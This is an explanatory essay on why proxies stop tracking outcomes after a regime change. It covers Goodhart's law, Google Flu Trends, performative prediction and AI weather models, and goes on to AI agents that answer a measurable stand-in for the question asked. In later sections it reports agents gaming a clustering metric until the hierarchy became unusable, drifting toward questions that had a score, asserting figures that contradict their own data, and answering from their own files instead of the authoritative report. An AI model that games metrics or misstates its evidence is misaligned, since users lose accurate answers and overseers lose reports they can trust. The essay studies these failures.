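Suppose instead that the mix stays at half and half, but the desk starts to close a ticket automatically when the customer has not replied for a few hours. Staff still solve 30 of every hundred hard problems within a day, but the software closes another 60 because the customer gave up, and only 40% of those customers stay. The closing rate rises to 90%. Customers with closed tickets are now less likely to stay than the others, so the proxy is negatively correlated with the outcome.

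Reweighting by difficulty leaves the forecast at 75%, because the mix of difficulty is the same as before. The true figure is 69%. The company could start recording which customers gave up, but the old data contain no such customers, so the agent would have to wait for new outcomes.

| | Original desk | Harder mix | Slower staff | Closed when customer gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets closed within a day | 60% | 42% | 42% | 90% |
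| Stay, if closed | 82.5% | 72.9% | 82.5% | 68.3% |
| Stay, if not closed | 63.8% | 61.0% | 69.6% | 75.0% |
| Stay, all customers | 75% | 66% | 75% | 69% |
| Forecast from the old link | 75% | 71.6% | 71.6% | 80.6% |

The "slower staff" column shows a desk that has lost some staff and closes 63% of easy tickets and 21% of hard ones. Its overall closing rate is the same as with the harder mix, but retention has not changed. The manager therefore can't tell from the closing rate alone whether she is about to lose 9 customers in a hundred or none.

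### What the transport formula assumes

Pearl and Bareinboim's formula, which carried the Spanish result to Germany earlier, is P′(Y | do(T)) = Σ P(Y | do(T), z) P′(z). It rests on an invariance, which is that each group responds to the treatment as it did before:

P′(Y | do(T), z) = P(Y | do(T), z) for every group z.

Liu and colleagues make a similar assumption when they apply their robust surrogate method to a new population. The old data must also cover every group in the new population. If Germany has a kind of customer that Spain lacked, there is no data to put into the formula for them.

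Pearl and Bareinboim check the invariance on a causal diagram. For each suspected difference between the two populations, they add a node with an arrow into the variable whose mechanism may differ. The formula is valid if T and z together block every path from the added nodes to Y once the arrows into T are removed. A difference in how many customers are new passes this test because z records it, but a difference that acts on Y directly fails because no recorded variable can block a direct path.

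They also derive a version for a difference that affects a variable between the treatment and the outcome, which is where one would like a proxy to be:

P′(Y | do(T)) = Σ P(Y | do(T), s) P′(s | do(T)).

With this version the German office would only have to measure its own closing rate under the chatbot. But the formula fails if an unrecorded cause, such as the difficulty of the problem, affects both S and Y. A ticket left open at the original desk usually meant a hard problem. At the slower desk more of the open tickets are easy, so an open ticket is a weaker sign that the customer will leave, even though customers' loyalty hasn't changed.

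### When relying on a regularity breaks it

Sometimes the regime changes because someone has started using the proxy. Two economists described this in the 1970s, and people often conflate their arguments.

Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, criticised forecasting a policy's effects with equations fitted to past data. Such forecasts assume that the equations' parameters, θ, are fixed. Lucas argued that they depend on the policy rule, λ, and should be written θ(λ), because the equations summarise decisions people made while expecting a certain policy. In one of his examples, households save much of an income increase they think is temporary and spend most of one they expect to last, so an equation fitted to years of temporary changes will underestimate how much they spend after a permanent tax cut. Lucas concluded that "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure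 of econometric models".

Past data in Britain had suggested a steady relationship between interest rates and the amount of money in the economy, and the authorities hoped to use it to control the money supply. After 1971 the relationship broke down. Goodhart, who advised the Bank of England, wrote in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1975) that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later paraphrased this in its familiar form, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The British episode is weaker evidence for this than the familiar wording implies, because the 1971 reforms also led banks to compete for deposits, which could have broken the relationship even if nobody had tried to exploit it.

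Lucas's argument is more useful to a forecaster because it explains what might stay the same after a rule changes. An analyst who knows what people want and what their options are can work out how they will respond to the new rule. Suppose the company announces a bonus for every ticket closed within a day. Staff can earn it by solving problems faster, or by closing the ticket and asking the customer to open another. A manager can't tell from the old log which they will do, but she could guess if she knows that closing a ticket the second way takes ten seconds.

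Researchers disagree about how often this matters in practice. Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, reviewed the literature citing Lucas and found almost no evidence that policy changes had altered fitted equations in the way he described. Lucas showed that a regularity can fail when policy changes, but not by how much. The main question is whether anyone whose behavior links the proxy to the outcome can notice the new policy and gain by reacting to it.

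### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends is the standard example of a proxy that worked and then failed. In *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009) estimated the share of visits to American doctors that were for flu-like illness, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published one to two weeks late. The team tested 50 million common search terms, kept the 45 that together best tracked the CDC's past figures, and fitted a simple equation relating those figures to the terms' combined share of all searches. On data held out from the fitting, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures, and were available within about a day.

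The original model then underestimated the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which came outside the usual season. After Google revised it, the model overestimated flu instead. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) reports that the revised model was too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011, and that in early 2013 it estimated more than twice the share of visits that the CDC reported.

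Lazer and colleagues give two explanations for the error in Google Flu Trends. The first is that the link between searches and flu was partly spurious from the start. With 50 million search terms and only 1,152 data points, some terms will match by chance, and the developers had to remove terms about high-school basketball, which has the same season as flu. The second is a regime change that Google caused. It had begun suggesting related searches, and in 2012 it began showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a cough. Both changes probably led to more flu searches by people who didn't have flu. As with the desk that closes tickets automatically, the same count came to mean something else. Lazer and colleagues could not tell how much of the error each explanation accounted for, because outsiders had no access to the search data.

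### Predictions that change what they predict

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a pneumonia study in which the model and the data were both sound, but doctors might have used them in a dangerous way. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate, scoring 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. But a simpler, rule-based model trained on the same data had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death.

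That pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did better than the average patient. The rule correctly predicted what would happen under existing care. If hospitals had used it to decide who could go home, they would have removed the intensive care that made it correct. The researchers chose logistic regression over the network because the network might have learned similar patterns that nobody could see. Caruana and colleagues later trained a readable model on 14,199 patients and found the asthma effect again, in a term that doctors could see and edit.

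Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) developed a theory of the general problem in *Performative Prediction*. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when people act on a model with parameters θ. A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that results from its use.

At the support desk, half of the customers whose tickets are still open after a day will leave if the company does nothing. The company starts phoning these customers, and phones more of them when the predicted risk, θ, is higher, so the share who leave becomes 0.5 − 0.4θ. The first model, trained before the calls began, predicts 50%, and after the calls 30% leave. A model retrained on that result predicts 30%, which leads to fewer calls, and 38% leave. The next two rounds of retraining give 34.8% and 36.1%, and the share who leave eventually settles at 35.7%, which matches the prediction.

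Retraining doesn't always converge. If the calls were so effective that the share leaving was 0.9 − 1.2θ, each round would overshoot by more than the last. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if ε is less than γ/β, where ε measures how strongly the data respond to the model, γ how sharply curved the loss is, and β how smoothly it varies. Even a stable model may not be the most accurate one. In the first example, always predicting 38.9% gives a slightly lower average squared error than 35.7%, because the higher prediction prompts more calls and these make customers' behaviour easier to predict, so a forecaster paid for accuracy would gain by exaggerating the risk that customers leave.

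*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2025) shows that a model can harm patients and appear more accurate as a result. In its radiotherapy example, patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the model correctly gives them a poor outlook, and doctors may decide to spare them the treatment. But fast-growing tumours may be the ones that respond best to radiation. The untreated patients then die early, as the model predicted, even though radiation might have helped them.

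The desk's own figures can produce the same result. Suppose 64% of customers with open tickets stay when an account manager phones every one of them, and 50% would stay without the calls. The company learns that these customers are more likely to leave than others and stops the calls because it thinks they are wasted. Overall retention falls from 75% to 69.5%. Meanwhile, the model gets better at telling customers who stay from those who leave. The chance that it ranks a random customer who stays above a random one who leaves, counting ties as half, rises from 0.62 to 0.68.

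A drop in calibration would reveal the problem here, because the model predicts that 64% will stay and only 50% do. But calibration can also drop when a prediction leads to a better outcome. If a company phones more customers because of a prediction and keeps them, the prediction will turn out to be wrong. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment has not changed anyone's outcome, and so was useless for the decision.

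### AI weather models outside their training range

Weather is a good setting for studying regime change because hurricanes, unlike people, don't react to forecasts. An AI weather model learns from past data how the atmosphere changes over several hours. The current state of the atmosphere is then evidence about a future storm, and the training data define the regime.

*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tests what happens when a storm is stronger than any in the model's training data. A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but missing from the record. The researchers trained 25 copies of the FourCastNet model on weather from 1979 to 2015, five on each of five versions of the data. One version was complete. Another left out every moment when pressure somewhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals,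 which roughly removes cyclones of Categories 3 to 5. A control version left out the same amount of data at random but kept the strong storms. The last two left out strong storms only in the North Atlantic or only in the western Pacific.

The test used 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, all with pressures that fell below 970 hectopascals. The models trained on complete data and the control models forecast these storms fairly well, though somewhat too weak. The models trained without any strong tropical cyclones forecast pressures that barely fell below 980 hectopascals. When the forecast started from a storm already stronger than any in their training data, these models predicted that it would weaken. They still did as well as the others on the usual measures of global accuracy.

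The models handled a change of ocean better than a change in the physics driving the storms. The training data without strong tropical cyclones still contained equally low pressures in storms outside the tropics, but those storms are driven by different physics, and including them did not help. Models that had missed strong storms in only one ocean did much better there than models that had seen none anywhere, because strong cyclones in the two oceans have similar dynamics. In the western Pacific, they matched the fully trained models on 3 of 13 storms.

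Later results seem hard to reconcile with this. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind model that predicts the position and wind speed of storms. Over 2023 and 2024, its average error in a storm's position five days ahead was 230 km, compared with 370 km for the leading physics-based ensemble. Three days ahead, its error in wind speed was 3.75 knots smaller than that of a specialised American hurricane model.

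The 2025 Atlantic season had three Category 5 hurricanes, and the National Hurricane Center's *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) also found that DeepMind's track forecasts were slightly better than the Center's own up to three days ahead. Lowry (2026) reports in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that the lead grew in 2026. By early September, the model was beating the official track forecasts by as much as 30% at five days and matching the official intensity forecasts. When Hurricane Isaias struck Florida in October, the main physics-based ensembles put its landfall too far west and at least a day late, according to Lowry's *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (2026). DeepMind's model, three days ahead, predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours.

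Both findings can be true, mainly because the successful model has seen strong storms. Alet and colleagues trained it on global weather data and a database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones. For each test, they retrained it on data through the end of the previous year. They write that their results challenge the view that machine learning does badly on extremes, and that training on cyclone records gets around the scarcity of data. This is a real advance, but it works by bringing extreme storms into the training range, a remedy consistent with Sun and colleagues' results. Isaias was a Category 2 storm, well inside that range. Finding out whether the DeepMind model can extrapolate would require training it without the strongest storms and then testing it on them.

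The two findings also partly concern different targets. A cyclone's track depends mostly on large-scale winds, which are not rare, and even Sun and colleagues' deprived models forecast tracks about as well as the others. Most of the AI models' lead in real seasons is also in track forecasts. Hurricane Melissa was one of the strongest Atlantic hurricanes on record. Slides by Reinhart, a forecaster at the Center, in *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges* show that DeepMind's was the top model for Melissa's track. The human forecasters beat every model on its intensity up to four days ahead.

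Other tests have found similar weaknesses. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026), Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues found that DeepMind's general weather model located about 90% of 41 storms in 2025 more accurately than the European physics-based ensemble, but underestimated their peak winds. They also cite a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues in which physics-based models did better on record-breaking weather. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather, an earlier AI model, predicted tracks better than physics-based models overall but worse for the rare storms that turn sharply. A good seasonal average is therefore strong evidence that a model will forecast the next ordinary hurricane well, but much weaker evidence that it will do so for an unprecedented one.

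### AI agents that give the wrong reason for a right result

A forecaster who knows why a proxy works has some idea of where it will stop working. Eulig (2026), in *Position*, tested whether AI agents that do science have this knowledge. The agents ran a simulation of a particle detector buried in ice and had to find out whether the arrival times of light could distinguish muons from electrons. They could place the particle's path 10 to 25 metres from the detector. Eulig called a result "Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism" if it held up in the conditions the agent presented as evidence, but the agent's explanation contradicted its own data or the agent applied it to conditions the data did not support.

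This happened in 4 of 20 runs with Claude Opus 4.6 and in 3 of 8 runs with two Gemini 2.5 models. In three of the Claude runs, the agents measured the fraction of light that arrived in the first fifth or quarter of each event. At 10 metres, this fraction averaged 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons, and the agents concluded that electrons produce a sharper initial flash. At 25 metres, it averaged 0.51 for both.

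Eulig recomputed the fraction on the same data with a fixed window of one nanosecond and got the opposite ordering at 10 metres, 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons. The agents' proxy for sharpness had reflected the amount of light instead. Electron events close to the detector produced about eight times as many photons as muon events, and a few late photons stretched the event so that most of the light fell in its first quarter. Farther away, the photon counts evened out and the signal vanished.

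Being honest about evidence did not keep the agents from making errors. In another set of runs, Eulig's instructions included a false claim about which particle has the sharper flash. All five Claude agents checked and rejected it, but one then defended a different measure by asserting that muon light is spread over 10 to 15 nanoseconds, when its own table gave 6.7. Five Claude runs with instructions to plan, test and challenge the conclusions had no such errors, but both Gemini models made the error under the same instructions.

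Eulig presents these runs as proof that the failure exists and makes no claim about how common it is. One person classified all the runs, they come from a single simulation, and the models are older than today's best. Still, the pattern matches the desk example. An agent that finds a link between closing times and loyalty, and attributes it to customers loving speed, will expect the link to hold when closing becomes automatic.

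### Warning signs before the outcome is known

Some of the signals people usually watch don't help detect this failure. Sun and colleagues' models, trained on data with a gap, kept their good global scores. They also agreed with each other. Every one of their forecasts for Hurricane Lee in 2023 had the storm weakening from the start, just before its winds rose by 85 miles per hour in a day. Agreement among forecasts is reassuring only if they could fail in different ways, and these models all had the same gap in their training data. The model in van Amsterdam and colleagues' setting can even become better at ranking people as it harms them.

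A more useful check is whether the new inputs lie within the range of the old data. This would have flagged the forecasts that started from storms already stronger than any in training, but not those that started two days earlier, when the storm was still ordinary. The check also has to cover combinations of variables. Checking pressure alone would have missed a Category 5 cyclone, because the deprived models' training data included such pressures in storms outside the tropics. At the support desk, a closing rate of 90% would be a reason to stop using the old link if the rate in the old log never exceeded 65%, even if the rise looked like good news.

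Proxies that used to move together can also stop doing so. If the closing rate rises because staff solve problems sooner, fewer customers should contact the company again about the same problem. If more of them do, a closed case probably no longer means what it used to. The company can see this in days rather than a year. Early cancellations are a small sample of the target itself, and the company can check the proxy again against full outcomes as they arrive.

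Eulig proposes testing the agent's explanation of why the proxy works by using it to predict the direction of a comparison under conditions the agent didn't use as support, then running that comparison. For example, "customers love speed" implies that customers with hard problems should also stay longer when their tickets close quickly, but in the original log they don't. This check caught four of Eulig's seven cases. Catching the other three required a second check, which recomputed a measure already known to be right. A real investigation may not have such a measure. Eulig also designed both checks after classifying the runs, so their perfect combined score doesn't estimate how well they would do on new runs. A wrong explanation can also pass the first check by luck, so passing is weaker evidence than failing.

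The easiest way to get warning that a proxy may no longer track the outcome is to find out what has changed. Somebody usually knows from the first day about a new bonus, a redesigned search page or a rule that closes tickets automatically. An agent that has only the log won't see these changes, so it should ask about them.

An old proxy still deserves trust when its link to the outcome doesn't depend on what changed. The barometer still works in the mountain town because the same physics connects pressure to storms there, and storms don't change their behavior in response to being measured. If a support desk's proxy has kept the same link to the outcome through two changes of staff, the desk has some reason to expect that link to hold through a third, but much less reason to expect it to hold after a chatbot is introduced.

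A proxy that has drifted can still be worth keeping if somebody can measure the drift. Lazer and colleagues found that Google Flu Trends alone had an average error of 0.486, compared with 0.311 for a projection from the CDC's own delayed figures. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.232, so the searches still carried information that the official data lacked. The European weather centre's AI model forecast hurricane intensity in 2025 less accurately than a simple climatological guess, but its errors were in a consistent direction, so the centre could correct for them. Lowry reports that a light correction introduced in August 2026 cut the error by a factor of three when the centre tested it on the 2025 storms.

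## How AI systems come to answer a measurable stand-in for the question

An agent can replace a manager's question about subscriptions with one about closing times without anyone intending it, because the question can change a little at each of several steps, and each change may look like a reasonable simplification. Unless she knows the answer rests on closing times, she won't think to ask whether they still indicate what they used to.

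### Where the question can change

To answer the manager, the agent has to read the request, choose a measurable definition of the outcome, find data, run a calculation and decide which result to report.

| Step | What the question requires | What the agent may do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the request | Ask whether customers will still subscribe after a year | Take "keep customers" to mean "keep customers happy with support" |
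| Choosing a definition | Count a customer as kept if she is still subscribed twelve months after the switch | Count her as kept if her ticket closes within a day |
| Taking the data at hand | Cover all customers | Use the log, which covers only the one in five who opened a ticket |
| Computing | Include every ticket | Drop tickets that have no closing time |
| Selecting a result | Report the result that bears on subscriptions | Report whichever measure improved most |

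The steps can come in a different order. An agent that opens the log first may pick a definition to fit the columns.

Some of these changes are ordinary mistakes. Suppose the chatbot receives 1,000 tickets in its trial month, closes 800 within a day and 100 later, and leaves 100 open. It has closed 80% within a day, but a script that drops tickets without a closing time calculates 800 out of 900, or 89%. If the agent meant to report the share of all tickets, 89% is wrong, and anyone who repeats the calculation carefully will find the error.

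Using closing times in place of subscriptions is question substitution. A second analyst who follows the same definition will get the same 80%. To tell a substitution from a mistake, one needs the correct values of both what the agent set out to compute and what the user asked for. In a substitution, the agent's answer matches the first value but not the second.

### A training label that changes the question

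Developers can change the question before any user asks it through their choice of label, the outcome a model learns to predict. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial algorithm that American health systems use to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and doctors. By industry estimates, tools of this kind cover about 200 million people a year. The algorithm uses a patient's insurance claims from one year, excluding race, to predict their total medical costs in the next. Health systems used the prediction to measure how much care a patient needed.

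The researchers obtained scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital and linked them to diagnoses, laboratory results and costs. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile for its programme. At that threshold, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic illnesses and White patients averaged 3.8.

The algorithm forecast costs about equally accurately for Black and White patients. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, probably because they face more barriers to getting care and trust it less. An accurate forecast of cost therefore understates how ill Black patients are. When the researchers simulated a selection without this gap by replacing healthier White patients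 above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, the Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

To isolate the effect of the label, the researchers trained three new algorithms on the hospital's data, changing only the outcome each one predicted. The table describes the patients each algorithm placed in its top 3%.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
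|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A developer could defend any of these labels, since each algorithm predicts the other two outcomes fairly well. But the choice of label almost doubles the Black share of the group that gets help.

The algorithm's manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Training the same model to predict an index that combined health and cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. Doctors could see the scores when they made many of the enrolment decisions, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients enrolled at the hospital, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked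 at random among patients with similar scores.

The new label, health, is also a stand-in. The programme is meant to help the patients who would benefit most from it, and identifying them requires estimating how much it would help different patients. Health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs benefit most, and changing the label from cost to health does not test that assumption.

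A support desk might train a model to predict how many tickets a customer will open and treat the result as a measure of dissatisfaction. Customers who have given up on support open few tickets, so the model would rank them among the happiest.

### Substitution while the model works

A model that predicts a fixed label makes the same substitution every time, but a language model gets a new question with each request and can make a new substitution each time. The idea of such substitution comes from psychology, where Kahneman and Frederick (2002), in *Representativeness Revisited*, proposed that people often answer an easier question in place of a difficult one. They called this attribute substitution. Jones and Steinhardt (2022), in *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, give the example of a professor who has to judge whether a job candidate will get tenure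 and instead judges how impressive the candidate's talk was.

Jones and Steinhardt used the idea to look for errors in Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. They asked for simple arithmetic functions with misleading names, such as a function named "product_plus_2" that adds its inputs. On 90 such requests, Codex was always right without the name and right less than 5% of the time with it. In 52–80% of cases, depending on where the name appeared, it wrote the function that the name described. They also asked for code to delete files that use every package in a list. With three or more packages, at least 80% of the programs deleted the wrong files, often every file that used any of them.

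These results are now of historical interest, and they don't establish that Codex took shortcuts for the same reasons people do. Jones and Steinhardt suggest a simpler cause for some of their findings. In the public code Codex learned from, a function's name may be a better guide to its contents than the description beside it.

### Programs that run and give the wrong estimate

*CAUSALVERIFY* (Zhang, Parra and colleagues, 2026) tests much newer models on causal analysis. It scores separately whether a model recognises a suitable method, specifies the right design, writes code that runs, and recovers the target estimate. The tasks use methods that economists rely on when they can't run an experiment, such as comparing how two regions changed after only one of them adopted a policy. Every task in CAUSALVERIFY has a reference estimate to recover, whereas CausalDS also includes questions with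 no identifiable answer.

In one part of the benchmark, seven models each wrote code for 100 invented studies. The benchmark's own program had already estimated the effect from the same data, and a model passed if its estimate was within 50% of that reference. Of the 700 programs, 426 ran without error, and 66 of those (15.5%) failed the check. Forty gave an estimate outside the tolerance, and the scorer found no estimate in the output of the other 26. With a tolerance of 10%, the failure rate was 27.2%.

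The models' written conclusions were little help in spotting incorrect analyses. According to a simple keyword search, they stated the right direction of the effect in 67.8% of the correct analyses and 60.0% of the incorrect ones.

The 15.5% failure rate depends on how the researchers scored the programs. They revised the scoring after collecting most of the outputs, and successive versions gave failure rates of 56.1%, 33.1% and 15.5%. The first version compared estimates with the effect built into the simulation, which even a correct analysis of a limited sample can miss. The 15.5% also does not separate programs that estimated the wrong quantity from programs that estimated the right one badly.

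Different models can make the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't establish that an answer is correct. On an earlier trial task, models from two companies both returned 5.075 when the reference value was 1.428, because both had run a standard routine on a truncated range of the data.

Another part of the benchmark separates the design from the calculation. Nine models read descriptions of 23 published studies and committed in writing to a design, including the estimand, the comparison group and the variables, before seeing any data. Each model then wrote code to carry out its design on several random versions of an invented dataset with the same structure as the study's. In a separate run, each model was given a reference design to use instead of its own, along with conventions such as how to calculate the standard error.

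| Share of runs that recovered the reference values | Model's own design | Reference design and conventions |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate and standard error | 15.0% | 51.5% |
| Estimate alone | 21.1% | 53.6% |
| Both, without the two Claude models | 9.3% | 39.4% |
| Both, where the code ran under both designs | 35.9% | 98.5% |
| Both, on six studies added later | 6.1% | 24.1% |

Where the code ran under both designs, the reference design and conventions removed almost all the errors. Those cases are a selected group, because models that wrote working code both times were probably stronger. Across all cases, 48.5% of runs still failed with the reference design, mostly because the program didn't run. The test allowed only one attempt, with a length limit and only a few basic software libraries.

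The comparison can't separate the effect of the design from that of the conventions. It may also favour Claude models, because agents from the same family built the reference designs and the datasets. On the last two of the added studies, where the researchers had fixed every convention in advance, only the two Claude models improved, while the others fell from 0.5% to zero.

The designs are the most direct evidence of substitution. Reviewers scored 187 of them and found that 47 (25.1%) had a serious mismatch they attributed to the model. In some, the model misread an estimand stated in the description. In others, it broke a stated rule about which cases to include, or transformed a variable when the description didn't call for it. Every task began with a stated question and a dataset chosen for it, so the benchmark can't measure how often agents would change a request as vague as the manager's.

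Running an agent several times can show that its answer is uncertain, but it may not reveal a misreading that the agent repeats. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) gave four models 50 real software bugs to fix, with five attempts at each. GPT-5 submitted a fix every time, but only 44% of its fixes passed the project's tests, and on 19 bugs all five attempts failed. The failed fixes for a given bug were much more alike than fixes for different bugs, which Mehta takes as a sign that the model kept misreading the bug report in the same way. However, fixes for the same bug usually change the same part of the code, so some similarity is expected even without a shared misreading. Some of the bugs may also have been too hard for the model even when it read the report correctly.

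### Drift towards whatever has a score

Long-running research agents choose many of their own intermediate questions, so they have many chances to switch to an easier one. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, describe this as a form of the streetlight effect, named after a joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because it is too dark to search where he dropped them. In their system, Station, six agents built on models from three companies investigate a question and publish papers for one another to read. Du and Chung gave the agents three questions from published papers, without the findings or web access, and counted how many of the roughly ten findings per paper the agents rediscovered.

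Station recovered 62.7% on average, compared with 15.4% for Codex Multiagent-v2, an OpenAI system in which one agent delegates work to others. Station's worst result, 41.9%, came on a question about how a type of neural network represents time. The agents could easily score how well a network remembered its inputs and often tried to raise that score. They rarely found the original paper's explanation of how some of these networks abruptly forget.

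Du and Chung had built two safeguards into Station. A supervising agent holds the others to their research plans for a set period, and every 50 rounds the agents have to consider whether human researchers would find their work important. Removing both safeguards lowered recovery on a different question from 75.8% to 57.9%, over three runs with them and three without. This suggests persistence helps, but the comparison doesn't directly test the streetlight effect, because nobody varied whether a score was available. The evidence that the score attracted the agents comes from the researchers' reading of the records.

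Counting rediscoveries also treats every finding outside the original paper as a miss, and Du and Chung accept that improving memory is worthwhile research. But other evidence suggests that the agents often chose poor questions. An author of one of the original papers rated 24 of the agents' proposals that went beyond that paper's findings, and gave three quarters of them 1 or 2 out of 5 because they focused too much on minor details.

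An agent can also defeat a metric's purpose by pursuing exactly the metric it is given. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports on an agent at Amazon that tuned a system for sorting millions of books into clusters and sub-clusters. The main score was the average similarity of books in the same cluster, with half the weight on the top level. The agent found that it could raise the score by allowing more clusters, since smaller clusters contain more similar books. At the deeper levels, clusters shrank to a single book and the hierarchy became unusable. The team limited the number of levels and added a measure of usability. Even so, none of the 15 runs, with more than 150 iterations in total, met all three of the team's criteria at once.

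Chandran and colleagues call this metric fixation. They think it happens because the agent treats a metric that somebody chose as the truth. They also conclude that the three criteria conflicted, so a better agent might have pointed this out but probably couldn't have met all three. They think a second Amazon system couldn't have this problem because it had only one metric. It seems more likely that the team wouldn't have been able to see the problem, because they would have had no other measure to compare with the first.

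An overall score can also mislead an agent when the agent selects a result. Suppose the company tests two chatbot settings on 1,000 tickets each, 50 of them from customers who want to cancel. Setting A closes 10 of those 50 and 794 of the other 950, or 80.4% overall. Setting B closes 40 of the 50 and 761 of the other 950, or 80.1% overall. An agent that picks the higher overall rate will choose A, which does worse for the customers most likely to leave.

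*Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (Srinivasan and Paragiri, 2026) describes a case in which an overall score hid regional losses while an agent was trying to improve a wildfire model. Two candidate formulas scored 0.6774 and 0.6767 overall, a difference within the noise. But the higher-scoring formula lowered the accuracy score for northern forests by 0.086, while the other lowered it by only 0.004. A separate judge, built on the same language model as the agent, rejected the higher-scoring formula because of this regional loss of accuracy. An agent working without the judge also made its forecasts for northern forests worse, even though its instructions required regional checks. The paper presents the judge's reversal of the ranking as a single clear instance, and nobody knows how often an agent without a judge would choose the worse candidate.

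### Answering from the agent's own file

An agent can use the wrong data even when one more step would get it the right data. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (Zhang, Chundur and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 158 multiple-choice questions that required running a water chemistry simulator. The simulator writes its results to a report, and the agent can also have it write chosen values to a second file. In one condition, the agent was shown the text of the report. In another, it received a table of contents and had to open the parts it wanted.

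When given the table of contents, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 did not open the report in 42–60% of runs and usually answered from the file they had designed instead. The researchers call this evidence substitution. Claude Sonnet 4.6 skipped the report in only about 10% of runs.

The agent's own file usually held the same value as the report but with more digits, and that difference alone caused errors. In one run, the report gave a pH of 2.751 and the agent's file gave 2.75065. The agent cut off the extra digits and chose 2.750. Question substitution occurred in other runs, where the file held a different quantity and the agent answered with that.

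The simulator always gives the same output for the same input, so the researchers could rerun all 11,007 of the agents' calls. They found that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 had computed the right value about as often in both conditions. In another test, they stopped GPT-5.2 just after a simulation and changed only how it received the report. Giving it the table of contents lowered its accuracy by 9.4 percentage points. GPT-5.4 skipped the report in about 40% of runs with no overall loss of accuracy, so checking its final answers wouldn't have revealed that it was skipping the report.

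The researchers then tried two instructions. Telling GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 to round correctly made no consistent difference. Telling the agents that the report was the authoritative source almost eliminated the skipping in all three GPT models, which then answered correctly about 99% of the time when they had seen the right value. At the support desk, the equivalent would be telling the agent to look up subscriptions in the billing system rather than in a table of "active" customers it had built from the ticket log.

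### Vague requests, missing data or training

Vague requests are the explanation with the most experimental support. When Zhang, Parra and colleagues gave the same model a precise design for the same data, the share of runs that recovered the estimate and its standard error more than tripled. The instruction about the simulator's report worked similarly, by settling a choice that the agent would otherwise have made.

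The scoring of the 187 designs also supports this explanation. Reviewers at first found serious mismatches in all but 23. The researchers then dropped a field about statistical conventions and set aside 318 mismatches on points that the descriptions had left open. After these changes, 140 designs had no serious mismatch. Most of the apparent misreadings were therefore choices that the descriptions hadn't specified. Vagueness can't explain the other 47 designs, because their descriptions did settle the points that the models got wrong.

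Asking an agent to explain how it understands a request doesn't seem to work as well as giving it a clearer request. When Mehta had models state their understanding of each bug before editing any code, Claude's success rate went from 65.2% to 64.8% and GPT-5's from 44.4% to 46.0%. An agent that has misread a bug report will presumably write down its misreading and continue.

The manager's agent can't measure retention because the data are missing, but substitution also happens when the data exist. The health algorithm's developers had diagnoses in the same insurance claims as the costs, and the simulator's report was always available. Researchers could test the missing-data explanation directly by giving an agent the same request with and without data on the target, but none of these studies did that.

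Another plausible explanation is that training rewards models for giving a definite answer, but it is the least tested. In another of Mehta's experiments, four models received reports of bugs that were no longer in the code, and all four changed the correct code in 60–90% of runs. This fits the explanation, but a bug report implies that there is a bug, so the request itself may have prompted the edits. The gap between Claude Sonnet and the GPT models on the simulator questions suggests that something about the model matters too, but Zhang, Chundur and colleagues did not determine what. A direct test would train two versions of an agent with different rewards for abstaining. The closest experiment is by Obermeyer and colleagues, who found that changing the label changed whom the algorithm selected, but they used simple predictors that could not abstain.

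### When a measurable definition is good practice

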